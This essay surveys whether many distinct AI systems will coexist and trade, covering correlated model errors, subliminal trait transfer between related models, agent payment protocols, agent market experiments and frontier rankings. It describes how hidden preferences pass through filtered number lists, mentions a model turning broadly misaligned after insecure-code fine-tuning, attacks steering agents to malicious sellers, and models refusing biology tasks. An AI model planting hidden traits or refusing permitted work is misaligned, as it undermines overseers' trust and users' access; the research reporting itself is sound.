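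Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to choose job applicants. Each firm interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of the models' agreement on whom to reject may be justified, because the firms were all filling the same job and some applicants suited it badly.

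Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because the error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who always answer 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

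### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions have no right answer, so models could differ on them without making mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers to vectors and found that the average cosine similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

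Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers are hard to interpret without a better comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In their tests, pairs of answers with clearly different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers similar. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded it two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

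The river example also makes models look more alike than most topics would, because "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Still, 80.5 percent of the answers from 15 newer models mentioned a river. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts could make the models' answers more varied.

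### Traits that pass between related models

Separately trained models can resemble each other because they learn from similar text. Models from the same lineage can also pass on traits through data that seem to have nothing to do with those traits. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

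1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat", but how often depends heavily on its training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87 percent of the time after training on 25,800 lists, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was a by-product of low-rank adaptation, but Feng and colleagues also produced it in other ways and found that full fine-tuning needed far more data.

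Traits pass much more easily between related models than between unrelated ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models whose training histories overlapped to different degrees. They counted a run as a success if the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. The gains in the table are increases in the probability of naming that animal.

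| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

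The first four rows are for Pythia models. Transfer between unrelated models is possible but usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

Skills can also pass this way between models that share a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered ordinary requests, and a student model learned from those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27 to 60 percent when it shared the teacher's base model. A student from another model family scored 9.5 percent, about the same as without a trained teacher.

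When a company trains a specialist on a large model's answers, and both models come from the same base model, the specialist may pick up a trait that nobody can see in the data. Ordinary text can sometimes also pass a preference to an unrelated model, which some researchers attribute to subtle hints that the filters miss.

### When a small change matters a lot

The cat experiment is also evidence that related models can behave very differently. The student with the rank-1 adapter differed from its base model by a very simple change, yet it gave a new answer most of the time. Feng and colleagues cite a more worrying case, in which a model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly in many unrelated situations. The number of trained weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

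Models with identical weights can behave very differently under different instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Throughout training, the student's instructions began with a statement that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers, compared with 0.9 percent when the instructions identified it as Qwen.

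A shared base model may hardly matter to someone choosing a product. A hospital needs a model that can read its records and use its software, and two versions of Qwen may differ more in how well they do this than two general models from rival developers. Fine-tuning can also introduce new faults, as in the insecure-code experiment, so versions of the same model don't share all their weaknesses.

### Many products with one weakness

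Suppose 1,000 companies each train a model from scratch, and each model has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. About 50 companies will have a flawed model, and there is practically no chance that most of them will. Now suppose the companies all fine-tune the same base model instead, which has a 5 percent chance of the flaw, and that fine-tuning removes the flaw in a fifth of cases.

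| | 1,000 independent models | 1,000 versions of one base model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models on average | 50 | 40 |
| Chance that a given company's model is flawed | 5% | 4% |
| Chance that most companies' models are flawed | almost 0% | 5% |

Each company is slightly safer with the shared base model, so it has little reason to pay for an independent one. But in the bad case, about 800 models fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats one of them could try it on the others.

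If their flaws were independent, three separately trained base models would all have the flaw in only 1 of 8,000 cases. Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers share many of their mistakes, which suggests that the true risk is higher.

The forecast of many AI services can therefore be right about the variety of work AI systems do but misleading about how robust such a world would be.

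A shared base model also makes some faults easier to repair. A developer that runs all the versions on its own computers can correct a fault once, in the base model, although it may have to retrain the adapters to fit the new weights. It can't correct copies of the old weights that other companies have downloaded and run themselves.

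## Buying and selling between AI agents

Companies that own different AI systems could sell each other the systems' services, even if all the systems came from one base model. Miller and Drexler proposed such software markets in 1988, and by late 2026 companies had built most of the parts needed for one. AI agents use these parts to buy things, but most of the payments that promoters count are not trade between agents, and there is very little evidence of specialized AI systems selling their skills to one another.

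### One purchase from request to payment

Suppose a drug company asks its AI agent for the shapes of ten proteins, and the agent buys the predictions from another firm's agent. The purchase could use three protocols, which are shared rules for how programs exchange messages:

1. The agent gets the protein sequences from the company's database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Databases and tools use MCP to describe what they offer in a standard way, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every model.
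2. It finds a seller through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what it can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it. The buyer then creates a task, and the seller sends back progress reports and results. Neither agent can see the other's memory or tools.
3. It pays through x402. The seller's server answers the request with a price and the web's old "402 Payment Required" code, which websites had hardly ever used. The buyer signs a payment and repeats the request. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. The server then delivers the predictions.

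AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that uses MCP to look up an account, then uses A2A to pass the case to a billing agent that can issue a refund.

Most x402 payments use USDC, a digital currency that tracks the US dollar. Card fees would be too high for such small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about 30 times the price.

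Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists three other payment standards and notes that each of the four does a different part of the job. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) describes the three. Google's AP2 lets a seller verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from shops while talking with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, is for purchases between machines. According to Dune's *Agentic payments*, MPP can charge for a single purchase or open a session, in which the buyer sets money aside and a meter counts usage until the two sides settle.

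MCP is already widely used. AI Central reports that its software kits had reached 97 million downloads a month by February 2026, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all adopted it. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, but support from all the main developers is good evidence that MCP has become the standard.

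It is less clear how widely A2A is used. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support it, but the Linux Foundation runs the project, and an organization can support a standard without using it much. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

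### How much agents pay

x402 payments leave a public record, so outsiders can count them. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis. The total on Base, a blockchain developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 percent of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

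Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined who was paying whom. They found 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, so Chainalysis was probably counting mostly the same ones. They traced where each paying account got its money and where the money went afterwards, then sorted the payments into three groups:

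| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of accounts | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: buyer and seller belong to the same linked group | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed: the money goes to someone outside any known group | 15% | 29% |

In November 2025, for example, three accounts paid themselves about 27 million times. In another case, 337 accounts funded by the same source made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98 percent of the money back to that source. Fake payments cost the people who make them almost nothing, because facilitators cover the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled only about $356,000.

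Independent trade was worth an estimated $188,000 to $20.3 million over the nine months. The lower figure counts only money that reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue from outside any linked group. The upper figure includes everything that could not be shown to be fictitious. Some payments within linked groups may be bookkeeping by companies that manage accounts for real customers, so the true figure could be well above the minimum.

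Chainalysis also found that the median time from a new account's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. A growing share of accounts are also topped up, which Grigera Naón takes as a sign that developers are paying for ongoing work. But if someone used a script to fund hundreds of accounts and have them pay the script's owner, those accounts would also spend quickly and need topping up.

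Even real purchases may not involve AI. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as other authorized transfers of USDC. Hodge, who works for the analytics company TRM, notes that an ordinary script can also make x402 payments. His team started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. They then looked for signs of an AI agent, such as small payments of varying size. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining money, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, seemed to come from agents, depending on how strict the test was. The test would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at a fixed price, so the estimate may be too low.

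Two other comparisons show how much the headline figures depend on what they include. Bitquery (2026) counted $2.6 billion in x402-style payments in August, but almost 90% of that went through a single contract that moves money between blockchains. Payments by agents on Base and Polygon, another blockchain, came to about $57,000, or less than half a cent each. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported $24 million in 30 days with about $3 million recorded on the blockchain, and the lower figure falls further when fake trades are excluded. The investment firm a16z has a stake in cryptocurrency's success, so its low figure is more credible.

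None of these counts covers all the trade between AI systems. Companies can also pay an AI provider by card or monthly bill, and those payments don't appear on a public ledger.

### What agents buy

For the question of how many AI systems there will be, what agents buy matters more than how much they spend.

| What changes hands | Example | Does it require specialized AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services for people | An agent orders a meal for its user | No |
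| Data and tools | An agent pays one cent to copy a web page | No |
| An AI system's skill | A general agent pays a specialist for a protein structure | Yes, if the seller is better or cheaper because it specializes |

Drexler and Hanson had only the last kind in mind. The first two need just one general model with a budget.

According to a16z crypto, most of the activity is in developer tools. Firecrawl charges one cent per query to collect web pages, Browserbase sells browser sessions, and Freepik sells AI-generated images. Freepik's sales come closest to the forecast, since a model that only writes text would have to get images from another model.

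Grigera Naón notes that agents also use x402 to buy help from a more capable AI model. The seller need not be a specialist. A cheap general model can pay an expensive one for help with a hard question, just as a cascade inside one company passes hard questions from a cheap model to an expensive one, except that money changes hands.

Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* describes a better example of a specialist: FoldRun, an agent that predicts protein structures and chooses between AlphaFold 2, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2 depending on the molecule. A scientist can add it to Google's general AI products, which send it protein sequences and get structures back. FoldRun is close to one of Drexler's services. But Google offers both FoldRun and the general products, so their exchange is not trade between independent owners.

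In a market of specialists, many sellers would also be buyers. A firm that sells protein predictions might buy literature searches from a second firm, which buys translations from a third. Ling and colleagues found that few sellers bought from each other. They measured how often payments between two accounts went in both directions and got 0.025, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. The 40 largest recipients also had almost no customers in common. Most of the network consisted of separate groups in which many accounts paid one recipient. Fake payments explain much of this pattern, but an honest company that sells data to thousands of customers would produce a similar one, so the pattern alone doesn't prove fraud.

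### Experiments with markets of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how AI agents trade. The larger version had 100 agents representing customers and 300 representing businesses such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted up to three dishes and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents questions, received offers and paid for one of them.

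The customer's gain was the value of the order minus its price. The researchers set the value at twice the average price if the order was complete and at zero if anything was missing. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $40 − $18 = $22, while one who pays $18 but doesn't get the parking they wanted loses $18.

When the search tool returned the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading models still did better than they would have by choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of extras such as parking. Asking questions therefore helped, since an agent could find out about the extras before it paid.

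When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, total customer gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however long the list was. They also tended to accept the first offer, so a quick reply gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses. If they haven't, a market with thousands of specialist sellers could bring buyers little benefit, because their agents would often choose the fastest specialist over the best one.

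Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested trade between AI agents with real goods. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already had, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

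All the agents in this market were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and they traded because their owners wanted different things.

Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

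Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. The participants were volunteers from one company and had little reason to cheat one another. If the results hold in tougher markets, people will want the most capable model to represent them, so they will use a few strong general models as negotiators rather than many specialists.

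### When to buy and when to make

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need in a market. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm avoids some of these costs by organizing the work itself, but it becomes harder to manage as it grows. A firm should therefore expand until doing one more job in-house costs as much as buying it in the market.

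Suppose a company needs to translate contracts. Its general model can do this for $0.50 per contract, and an outside specialist charges $0.20. Buying adds other costs: $0.05 to find a seller and agree on terms, $0.10 to check an unfamiliar seller's work, and a 1 percent chance of losing $20 because the seller leaks the contract, which adds $0.20 on average. The total is $0.55 per contract, so the company should use its own model, even though the specialist charges less than half of what the model costs.

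| Situation | Buy | Make | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $0.55 | $0.50 | Make |
| Reliable ratings cut the cost of searching and checking to $0.05 in total | $0.45 | $0.50 | Buy |
| The seller pays for half of any loss | $0.45 | $0.50 | Buy |
| The seller pays for half of any loss, and the general model's cost halves | $0.45 | $0.25 | Make |
| The job is ten times as large, with the same extra costs | $2.35 | $5.00 | Buy |

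The last row suggests that trade between AI systems should begin with large jobs, where the extra costs matter least. Most x402 payments are for a few cents or less, so they only make sense for purchases that need almost no searching or checking, such as a web page from Firecrawl but not a legal translation.

The "make" column usually involves buying too, because most companies rent their general model from its developer. So the choice is often between one large supplier the company already knows and a new specialist for each task.

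Finding sellers is still difficult. When Ling and colleagues checked the 910 websites listed in Coinbase's catalogue as accepting payment on Base, only 52 percent returned a working request for payment. About three quarters of the catalogue's listings came from two sources that had earned roughly $2,200 between them. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate the search to steer agents towards malicious sellers.

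Checking what one has bought matters even more because the x402 protocol offers no refund if the seller delivers nothing or the wrong thing. A buyer can often check software by running it, but the only sure way to check a predicted protein structure may be months of laboratory work. A seller's reputation is very important for purchases that are this hard to check. A2A's agent cards can carry a signature that proves who published them, but it doesn't prove that the agent is any good.

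Liability is also unsettled. Hodge notes that few owners register their agents, nobody verifies the claims of those who do, and no person approves each payment. A company whose agent buys bad advice may not know whom to sue. These problems are smaller inside a company, which knows who runs each agent and can correct it.

This may be why companies also use A2A for their own agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant that the data company Eon built from several specialist agents. Eon used A2A to connect three of them that had to run as separate programs. The protocol did not pass on who had asked a question or enough information about the sources for a second person to check the answer. Eon would choose A2A again, however. Its engineers could fill such gaps because they controlled both sides, whereas two companies would first have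 to agree on a solution.

Private data can discourage trade between AI agents or create a reason for it. A drug company may not want to send a protein sequence to an outside agent, because the sequence reveals what the company is working on. But a hospital could train a model on its patients' records and sell the model's answers without sharing the records or the model. This may be the longest-lasting reason to trade AI skills, since a better general model doesn't give anyone else access to the records.

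Skills that don't depend on private data are easier to share as files. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists Agent Skills, an open format for packaging expertise that different agents can reuse. If a file of instructions is enough to make a general agent good at preparing tax returns, the agent's owner has to get the file only once and has no reason to pay a tax agent for every return.

AI could reduce many of the costs of using a market. Bansal and colleagues expect agents to ask sellers about options that a person would have to ask about by phone, and an agent could read a contract in seconds. But AI can also make it easier to organize work inside a company. Coase noticed that the telephone had both effects, since it made it easier to deal with distant suppliers and to manage distant employees. He argued that such an invention makes firms smaller only if it lowers the cost of using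 the market more than the cost of organizing work inside the firm. Nobody has yet measured which of these costs AI reduces more.

### The forecast restated for agents

Two 2025 papers by Tomašev and colleagues revive the forecast that many AI systems will exist and trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. A simulation like Magentic Marketplace has almost no permeability, while a market where agents spend their owners' savings is highly permeable, so a crash there could hurt people who never used it.

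Tomašev and colleagues think a sandbox economy can't be useful if it is completely sealed off. They want legal and technical safeguards in place from the start, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react.

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, and describes two ways this might happen. The agents could form a single organization, like the employees of a corporation, or each could pursue its own interests in a market, where prices combine what all of them know. The paper cites Drexler's services as a precedent and makes the same argument about prices that Miller and Drexler took from Hayek.

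The payment data are a problem for the market version, which needs agents that both buy and sell. They don't count against the corporate version, because a company doesn't have to pay its own agents. But a corporation of agents has one owner, and its members could all be copies of one model with different tools.

Another objection is that a single model might later replace the group. If several agents with complementary skills can do something none of them can do alone, a developer can record how they did it and train one model on the records. The paper claims only that general intelligence *may initially* appear in a group, so the later success of a single model wouldn't refute the claim. It would be easier to test if it said that a group of weaker agents will do important work that the best single model can't do with the same amount of computation.

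Markets of AI agents would need rules even if this forecast is wrong. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes the idea of a distributed AGI seriously but also considers AGI arriving as a single system, which would still have to deal with weaker agents, institutions and people. Project Deal illustrates why rules are needed, because its participants got worse prices when a weaker model represented them and would have had no way of knowing if Anthropic hadn't compared the results.

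## Several general models of nearly equal ability

People who want a highly capable general model to bargain for them can choose among several developers, whose best models are close in ability. So several AI systems with different weights, lineages and owners can exist even if none of them specializes.

### How close the leaders are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work into an overall score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first in late October. Google took the lead a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and lost it in November to Claude Fable 5.2 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The November scores for OpenAI and Google come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google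 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's best model | OpenAI's best model | Google's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| October 28 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| November 18 | 65 | 62 | 61 |

All three companies have led at some point in 2026. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* describes a three-way tie in January, with OpenAI narrowly ahead. By February Google led by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

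The size of the gaps depends on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on an earlier version of the index. Less than a month later, on the new version, Argon was 7 points behind.

The gaps between developers are also clearer on very difficult tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 19.3 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 16.4 percent, and Google's best model solved 10.9 percent. The true gap may be larger, because safety filters sometimes stopped the two leading models from attempting a task.

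Ordinary users seem to notice much less difference. On the website Arena, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and their votes determine each model's score. In the last full week of November, the top ten models were within 26 points of each other, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual scale for such scores, a 26-point lead means winning about 54 percent of comparisons. The top ten included models from Google, Anthropic and Meta but none from OpenAI, whose model did best on Kan and colleagues' difficult tasks.

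### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 led for about a year before Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed 17 times by June 2026, and that the median leading model stayed first for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest in that period, for just over three months.

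Some of these changes happened when a developer replaced its own leading model. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one developer to another since March 2023. Frequent changes also don't prove that the runners-up are close. If every new model were far better than the one before, the lead could change every few weeks while the gap between first and second place stayed large.

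### How far behind the open models are

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. If these models are nearly as good as the leading ones, many companies can own a capable general model without paying to train it. Researchers often measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones as the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar lag on a different index, where in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows a longer lag in some fields, and Epoch AI also finds a longer average lag between Chinese and American models.

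| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, questions about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. When Artificial Analysis switched to an index based mostly on private data in October, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Its developer had not yet released the weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

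An open model can still be good enough for most jobs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid growth.

### Why the leaders stay close, and why there are so few

Developers find it hard to keep a good method to themselves. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training such a model in January 2025. Even when a company reveals no details, competitors can learn from its success which approach is worth trying.

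Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Most developers buy chips from Nvidia, and Google rents its own chips to competitors, including Anthropic. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation, although the competitor's terms of service usually forbid this.

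These links help explain why the leading models are so similar, even in many of their mistakes, but a leading model is still expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Much of that pays for serving customers rather than training. But few companies could afford even a small part of it, so a newcomer that copies a competitor's methods may still lack the computers to use them.

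### Different strengths, but little to trade

No model led on all nine tests in the October index. Claude Opus 5.5 led on three, and five other models split the remaining six. The table compares the top two models on four of the tests. The last column shows what a customer could get by always using the better of the two.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
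| Changes to real software | 46% | 42% | 46% |
| Scientific research on a computer | 59% | 63% | 63% |
| Difficult questions from many fields | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| Research-level physics | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Average | 58.5% | 60.3% | 62.3% |

Using both models adds only 2 points to what GPT-6 Astra achieves alone. The scores measure which tasks a model can do, not how many it can do in an hour. If they did measure output per hour, Opus would give up about 1.3 physics problems for each software task and Astra about 1.7. Each model would then have a comparative advantage, but the gains from trade would be much smaller than for systems A and B, which gave up 1 and 3 translations per proof. As long as both developers can run enough copies, a customer can buy each service from whichever model is better at it, and neither model has to trade with the other.

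Most of these strengths don't last long enough to count as specialties either. The lead in the test of scientific research passed from OpenAI to Google and back within three weeks. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims first place in tests of legal research and tax work, but a competitor's next model could easily score higher.

Anthropic's strength in coding has been more persistent. One of its models led a separate index of coding agents in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and another led in October. Google's Neon had caught up by mid-November, but Arena's voters that month still ranked three Anthropic models highest for designing web pages and apps.

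Many customers use several models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, and found that apps commonly used more than one at a time. He also found that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others took users from competitors. He concluded that models differ in quality and in which customers they suit. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its users probably switch more than most customers do.

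An app's developer may use several models even if they all have the same strengths, for example to have a backup when one provider's service fails or to send easy requests to a cheaper model. Price differences are often larger than differences in ability. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost $10.04.

### Krugman's theory of trade between similar producers

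Ricardo's theory can't explain why countries with similar workers and technology sell each other cars. The economist Paul Krugman explained it in 1979 without assuming any difference in ability. In his theory, consumers like variety, and each product has a fixed cost, such as the cost of designing a car.

Suppose two identical countries each make 10 models of car. Once they trade, the combined market might support 15. Five models disappear, but buyers in each country can now choose from 15 instead of 10. Each remaining model also sells more cars, so its design costs less per car. Both countries gain, although neither is better than the other at making cars.

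Training a general model is also a fixed cost, so a simplified version of Krugman's theory can estimate how many developers a market supports. Suppose customers spend *R* a year on AI models and divide it equally between *n* developers, each of which spends *F* a year on training. If a developer that raises its price by 1 percent loses *ε* percent of its sales, the most profitable price leaves it with a share 1/*ε* of its revenue after running costs. New developers enter the market until this share only just pays for training:

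*R* / (*n* *ε*) = *F*, so *n* = *R* / (*ε* *F*)

The table uses made-up figures.

| Customers' yearly spending (*R*) | Yearly training cost per developer (*F*) | Sensitivity to price (*ε*) | Number of developers (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 billion | 2 | 5 |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | 5 | 2 |
| $400 billion | $20 billion | 2 | 10 |
| $400 billion | $40 billion | 2 | 5 |

A growing market supports more developers only if training costs grow more slowly than spending. If customers see the models as interchangeable, they react strongly to prices and the market supports fewer developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which providers with no protection from competition cut prices until they earn nothing from customers and leave the market.

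Recent price cuts suggest strong competition. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that in late October OpenAI released a mid-tier model at half the price of its predecessor. Two days later Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon with a temporary 50 percent discount. OpenAI then priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra.

Differences other than ability may reduce this competition. Kan and colleagues rank OpenAI's newest models first but find them extremely unpleasant to work with, and they suspect that Gemini 4 Neon is popular online more because it is pleasant than because it is capable. Neon also did best on their biology tasks, but they think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more of the tasks. A biologist might therefore choose Neon even if the other models are just as good at biology.

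Krugman's theory fits AI less well in two ways. It assumes that each firm is too small to affect the others, whereas a few AI developers can react to each other's prices. It also assumes that each variety has its own fixed cost, but an AI developer can cheaply adapt one base model to give it a different manner or different rules about what to refuse. Customers' taste for variety might then support many versions of one model, but not several independently trained models. Still, a customer who worries about depending on a single company has a reason to keep a second supplier in business, and a company with other sources of income, such as Google, can keep developing models even if they lose money.

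### Whether the leaders will stay close

AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. If a better model speeds up its owner's research, a small lead could grow, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. Imitation narrows the lead. Suppose the leader is 4 points ahead, competitors close 15 percent of the gap each month by copying its methods, and the leader's better AI widens the gap by a fixed percentage each month.

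| Monthly widening from better AI | Monthly narrowing from imitation | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 15% | 7.2 points |
| 30% | 15% | 21.4 points |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that close competition could end even after years. A gap that used to shrink could start to grow if automated research becomes only somewhat more effective.

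So far, followers have caught up quickly. Before September 30, Google's best model was 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, and four weeks later Google was in first place. Kan and colleagues admit that earlier in the year they had predicted the demise of Google's Gemini models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, said in an interview that the company's recent progress came from using AI models to help build better ones. If he is right, automated research can help a follower too. But Mathur's account includes no figures from him, and he has an interest in making Google's progress look impressive.

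A developer without a leading model may still benefit from automated research, because it can often buy access to a competitor's model and use it to write code or run experiments. Competitors can limit this by restricting access. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers.

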